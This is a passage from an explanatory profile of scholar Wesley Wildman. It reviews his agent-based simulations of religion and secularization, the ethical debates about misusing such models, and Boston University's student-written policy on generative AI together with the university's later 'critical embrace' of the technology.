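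Shults and colleagues anticipated some of these complaints. They admit that the explanation may look trivial, but answer that the behaviour of many agent-based models seems obvious once it has been explained. They claim only that their model is new, not that the explanation is. They also tried other kinds of social network, another way of drawing hazards and different starting levels of anxiety, and the results held. This is good evidence that those three choices did not matter, but the tests did not change the model's basic assumptions. Their largest worry was that quite different assumptions could produce the same pattern. They mention leaving out politicians who stir up religious groups, a serious omission given that their own account of Gujarat includes the chief minister's endorsement of a strike after the fire.

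Publicity for the model went much further. The University of Oxford's *AI systems shed light on root cause of religious conflict* (2018) said that the findings could be applied to any occurrence of religious violence, and that anxiety led to violence in 20% of the scenarios. The model contains no violence, as the press release acknowledges, so it is hard to see where that figure came from. In Boston University's *Prof. Wesley Wildman featured in BU Today for Simulating Religious Violence movie* (2024), Wildman also said that simulations reveal "the conditions under which extremism can lead to violence". He may have had other models in mind, but this one can support a claim only about anxiety.

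### From losing religion to the fate of civilizations

In "Post-Supernatural Cultures" (2020), Wildman, Shults, Diallo, Gore and Justin Lane asked when most people in a society stop believing in supernatural beings, and when they might start again. They combined several existing explanations of secularization in one simulation. Widespread unbelief emerged only under specific conditions that are hard to produce and maintain. A society could settle into unbelief, but it was then easier to disrupt than a society held together by religion. They attributed this to evolved habits of mind that keep drawing people towards supernatural beliefs, much like the "evolutionary default" in Wildman's philosophy. They built those habits into the simulation, so the fragility of unbelief follows partly from that assumption and isn't independent evidence for it.

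In *Modeling religion* (2024), Wildman and Shults apply simulation to much larger changes: the Neolithic transition to farming, the Axial Age (the period in the first millennium BCE when several major religious and philosophical traditions emerged) and the modern era. They had already published models of Çatalhöyük, a Neolithic town in what is now Turkey, and of the Axial Age. The American Academy of Religion's *Modeling Religion and the Future(s) of Civilization* (2026) summarises their main claim, that religion helped to cause these transformations. Wildman and Shults combine theories about ideology and politics, material and social conditions, and human minds and group loyalty, and use simulation to work out how the causes interact. They also want to explore possible futures for religion.

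A simulation is useful here because theories of this size are usually told as stories, and gaps in a story are easy to overlook. A programmer has to decide exactly what raises or lowers each quantity, and critics can then change one rule and see what happens. But nobody can survey the beliefs of Neolithic farmers. Archaeologists can supply broad patterns, such as when towns grew or burial customs changed, but several different models might reproduce them. If a simulated society takes up farming sooner when its people share rituals, the researchers have shown that religion could have had that effect, but they would need evidence against rival explanations to show that it did.

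The book's warmest published praise is in its foreword, where the sociologist David Voas calls Wildman and Shults polymaths and says he thinks the subject needs their breadth. Voas has worked with them on several models, so he knows the research well but is not an outside judge. Scholars discussed the book on a panel in October 2024, where Wildman responded to them, and the American Academy of Religion scheduled another panel for its November 2026 meeting. Salazar (2025) reviewed *Modeling Religion* in two pages for the *Journal of Contemporary Religion*.

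### Models with data to answer to

The team's work on modern secularization is easier to test, because researchers have asked people about their religion for decades. Gore and colleagues used existing data sets to forecast changes in religiosity and existential security, the degree to which a society protects its members from poverty and other dangers. In their model, agents influence one another through social networks that depend partly on education. The forecasts were more accurate than those from two alternative methods for the countries and periods studied. This is much better evidence than the anxiety model offers, because the forecasts could have turned out worse. It still does not prove that the agents change their minds for the same reasons as real people, because a model with wrong psychological assumptions can still predict the totals accurately.

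The Modeling Religious Change Project continued this work. In 2023 Ivan Puga-Gonzalez, Voas, Wildman and others published a simulation that separates three possible sources of secularization: people changing as they age, events that affect everyone at once, and less religious generations replacing their elders. In 2024 the team published a data set that makes answers about religion comparable across several international surveys. Researchers can use such data to compare a model with many countries instead of choosing a country that fits the model.

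By June 2025 Wildman, Voas, Shults and others had submitted a paper on the causes of religious decline in secular settings. Other papers then under review covered disputes over "woke" politics in Norway from 2014 to 2023 and suicides in Montana from 2012 to 2021. Wildman had also won a 2025 grant of $412,243 for a project called "Decision Support for the Cessation of Military Conflict", whose funder he does not name.

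In 2020 Wildman, Diallo and others published "The Artificial University", a model to help universities make decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. In its 2025 announcement, Just Horizons Alliance called the pandemic simulations "accurate" and said they had guided university leaders on reopening. It did not compare predicted infections with actual ones, which readers would need to judge the claim.

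## What has he done and said about the ethics of simulation and AI?

Wildman came to AI ethics through his own models. Governments can rarely try out a policy on real people first, so he and his colleagues hoped that officials would test it on simulated people. That raised the questions of whether a simulated society is realistic enough to trust and what would happen if someone with bad intentions used it. In *The Ethics of Computer Modeling and Simulation* (2018), Shults, Wildman and Dignum proposed a framework for analysing the ethics of the whole practice.

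### Morality inside the model

In *Minding morality*, Diallo, Shults and Wildman (2020) agree with other modellers that it would be unethical not to simulate a risky policy in a complex setting. Their example of a good policy gone wrong is Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine. It protects children who have already had the disease, but in other children it acts like a first infection and can make a later infection more dangerous. A small number of children in the Philippines died as a result, and opponents of vaccination routinely cite the case.

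Their main argument is that policy simulations are unreliable if they leave out a society's moral norms. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, epidemiologists modelled how much restrictions would reduce infections but left out the values and social ties that affect whether people obey them.

To test the argument, they took an existing agent-based model of a Western city with a majority and a minority group. The simulated people marry, have children, grow old and die, and they form their attitudes through contact with one another. In the baseline version, anyone can interact with anyone. In the second, norms make some interactions less likely, depending on the age, sex and group of the two people. For example, two majority men who meet in the neighbourhood can interact freely, but a majority man never interacts with a minority girl. The third version keeps these norms and adds a policy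 of encouraging all children to mix.

They ran each version for thirty simulated years and measured how suspicious people were of the other group and how far the population shared the same norms. Both measures started at 0.5.

| Version | Suspicion, everyone | Suspicion, minority | Shared norms, everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| With norms | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
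| With norms and the policy | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The norms alone cut the minority's suspicion by more than 40%, but someone who compared only the first and last rows would credit the policy. Diallo and colleagues conclude that nobody can trust a policy simulation that ignores the relevant norms.

The experiment is a good warning against comparing a policy with the wrong baseline. But the policy was also very weak. The researchers implemented it by raising every value for contact between children to 1, the maximum. Of the 32 values, 26 were already 1, so changing the other six was unlikely to make much difference.

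The experiment also cannot show that adding norms makes a simulation more accurate, because the researchers compared simulated cities only with each other. They say they are not trying to validate these particular results. One humanities scholar estimated the values for the norms, drawing on experience, the literature and talks with colleagues. When the researchers halved every value below 1, the total number of interactions did not change significantly, so they inferred that having norms of some kind matters more than having exactly the right ones. But they did not report how this affected suspicion or shared norms, the results a policymaker would care about.

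### An accidental "assassination criterion"

Wildman talked about misuse in an interview for Sigal Samuel's Atlantic article *Artificial Intelligence Shows Why Atheism Is Unpopular* (2018). The "artificial intelligence" in the title was agent-based modelling. He called the models "equal-opportunity insight generators" and said that a military user could get targets from them.

The case he had in mind was a model he had built years earlier to find out why some extremist groups last and others fall apart. One of the most important factors turned out to be a charismatic leader who practises what he preaches. Wildman saw at once that this implied a rule for assassinations: kill the consistent leaders and leave the inconsistent ones alone. He had already published the results, and he did not know whether anyone had used them to select drone targets. He assumed that researchers working in secret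 had probably thought of the idea already, but he could not rule out that they had got it from his model.

He was also worried about the models of secularization, because anyone who knows what makes a society less religious also knows how to stop the process. They could do so by setting off an ecological disaster, for example, a possibility he said "keeps me up at night."

Neil Johnson, a physicist who models terrorism, told Samuel that Wildman was overstating the power of the models. Removing one factor might reliably stop secularization in a simulation, but Johnson called that "a cartoon of the real world", where the causes may be connected differently. He found the research useful but wanted people to treat its results as opinions, like a doctor's, rather than as predictions. Samuel found this consoling, because if the models are weaker than their makers think, the ethical danger is smaller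 too. That is only partly true, since a government that believed in a bad model could still kill people because of it, and the killings would not achieve their purpose.

Wildman and Shults responded to the worry about misuse by working openly and speaking publicly about the dangers. "I'm operating as a modeler and as an ethicist," Wildman said. Openness lets critics check the work, but it also helps the people Wildman and Shults fear. Shults admitted that someone could use the online code to work out how to make a group more anxious about outsiders, but he argued that others would do such work anyway, with less transparency.

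*Computer Simulations and the Ethics of Predicting Human Behavior*, a Prindle Institute commentary on the Atlantic article, replies that people remain responsible for what they do even if someone else would have done it. (The commentary credits Shults's argument to Wildman, though Samuel reports that both men favour carrying on openly.) It also doubts that talking about the dangers would do much to reduce them, but accepts that merely running a simulation may not be wrong. Deciding whether to publish a result like the assassination criterion is harder, and a general policy of openness does not settle it.

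### Students write the rules for ChatGPT

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wildman dropped his lesson plan for a new undergraduate course, Data, Society and Ethics, and asked the students to write a policy on using AI text generators in their class. They discussed what counts as cheating, which skills they wanted to build, and what their families, professors and future employers could fairly expect. They returned to the subject at every session until they agreed.

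Boston University's *Policy on the Use of AI Text Generation* (2023) lists 47 student authors. They called their rules the Generative AI Assistance policy, or GAIA. The main ones were:

- Students credit an AI tool whenever they use it, even if they take only ideas from it.
- They attach their whole exchange with the tool to the assignment and explain how and why they used it, for instance to save time or get past writer's block.
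- They do not use AI in class tests or assignments unless the exercise is about AI.
- Instructors treat work done without AI as the baseline for grading and use a lower baseline for work done with it.
- Instructors check work with AI-detection software and penalise unreflective copying, down to a mark of zero.

The "lower baseline" meant that students who started from AI text had to improve it substantially to earn a good grade. In *BU creates standards for chatbots in the classroom* (2023), Wildman told The Boston Globe, "Once you get something from a generative AI, you have to improve on it."

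The class had meant the policy only to govern itself and offer others a blueprint. But the Faculty of Computing and Data Sciences refined it and adopted it by a unanimous vote. Boston University says Azer Bestavros, the head of the faculty, announced the vote on March 21, 2023. In the university's *Student-Designed Policy on Use of Generative AI Adopted by Data Sciences Faculty*, Bestavros called the policy a baseline that professors could adapt to their own courses. It was permissive for a time when public school systems in New York City, Los Angeles and Seattle had banned students from using ChatGPT.

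The policy's weakness was that it relied on students to be honest, even though those who declared using AI faced tougher grading than those who used it and kept quiet. The students knew about this kind of problem, and wrote that parts of the policy were unenforceable and depended on goodwill and "honorable character". They also expected to need new rules once companies sold subscriptions that only some students could afford.

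### The university's "critical embrace"

That September the university's provost set up an AI Task Force to consider generative AI in teaching and research across the institution. Wildman led it with Ioannis (Yannis) Paschalidis, an engineering professor who directs the Hariri Institute for Computing. The provost wanted, among other things, to start a shared collection of good uses and misuses, according to Boston University's announcement (2023).

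In its report, published on April 11, 2024, the task force mainly recommended that the university "critically embrace" generative AI and not impose a general ban. In a memo on the report, Boston University (2024) explained that graduates in every field would need to know how to use AI. BU Today's *AI Task Force Report Recommends Critical Embrace of Technology and Cautious Use of AI-Detector Apps* reports that, under this approach, professors should state their AI policy in the syllabus, and every academic unit should teach students what AI is, what it can do and how best to use it.

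In their policy, the students had told instructors to use detectors, so the advice to be cautious about them was a change. Without reliable detection, the students' grading scheme depends even more on people admitting that they used AI.

Wildman told The Daily Free Press, the student newspaper, that administrators wanted students to be able to use AI but also be aware of its limitations and ethical problems. He said the university was asking each department to write its own policy, in line with the general approach. Paschalidis stressed that individual teachers should choose whether and how to use AI in their classes.

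The task force had also proposed administrative structures to support all this. In April 2025 the university launched an AI Development Accelerator to coordinate its work on AI. Wildman sits on the Accelerator's academic advisory council. The Accelerator opened TerrierGPT to faculty and staff in June and to students later in the summer. Boston University's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as a gateway to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. Because it is free to everyone at the university, it partly solves the students' problem with paid subscriptions. The Accelerator also runs a course on using AI, which several instructors planned to make a prerequisite for their spring 2026 classes, according to Boston University's *AIDA January Update for Faculty and Staff*.

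In a more sceptical article in The Nation, *What Happens When Universities Offer a "Critical Embrace" of AI?*, Huynh (2025) reported that colleges themselves were now pressing students to use AI, even as researchers warned of long-term harm. Wildman's class had set limits on a tool that students were already using. The university went well beyond that by emailing every student an invitation to an official chatbot, though it can answer that each professor still decides whether to allow AI in a course.

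### Teaching AI ethics

Wildman's classes on the subject have grown quickly. His CV gives these enrolments:

| Term | Data, Society and Ethics (undergraduate) | AI Ethics (graduate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2023 | 45 | |
| Fall 2023 | 33 | 14 |
| Spring 2024 | 62 | |
| Fall 2024 | | 44 |
| Spring 2025 | 125 | |

By spring 2025 the undergraduate course was called Data, Society, and AI Ethics. Boston University describes Wildman's undergraduate and graduate AI ethics courses as required, so the growth may reflect the number of students taking data science degrees more than the appeal of the subject or the teacher. Either way, a theologian teaches ethics to a large share of the university's future data scientists. Undergraduates learn methods of ethical analysis and apply them to real cases. Boston University lists writing a ChatGPT policy as one of the exercises.

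Wildman also taught a seminar on AI and religion to 14 students at the School of Theology in fall 2023, and he chaired the school's AI committee in 2024–2025.

### What he has said in public

Most of Wildman's quoted remarks on generative AI date from 2023 and are about education. In Boston.com's *BU department unanimously adopts new AI policy* (2023), he called treating AI writing as plagiarism a short-term fix and said universities had to find a way to incorporate the technology. He told Boston University that professors had a "sacred duty" to students, parents and employers to rethink their teaching. He was responding to a new chatbot that could write a passable student paper, and to what he described as tremendous confusion among students and teachers. These remarks show how one university reacted to ChatGPT in its first months, but they are a poor guide to his views on the far more capable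 systems that followed.

He also discussed the ethics of AI that year on several podcasts and in a live question-and-answer session on Reddit. Boston University's notices of the Reddit session and of one podcast, *The Crux of the Story*, list the topics but none of his answers.

Wildman's CV lists the titles and dates of his later talks. In June 2024 he gave a keynote in Colorado on the question of what machine learning is and how risky it might be to extend human thinking with machines, but the title does not indicate his answer. In February 2025 he gave the keynote on ethics at a Boston University symposium on AI.

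In November 2024 Wildman presented "An Integrated Theory of Cognitive Companion Construction" to scholars who study religion through cognitive science. By June 2025 he and Shults were editing a book on cognitive companions, *Out of Our Minds*. It is unclear from the titles whether the term covers chatbots, gods, imaginary friends or all of them.

His quoted remarks do not show his views on catastrophic risk from AI, government regulation or alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend). His support for "critical embrace" does not show them either, because someone could want students to learn to use chatbots and also want strict limits on the companies that build them.
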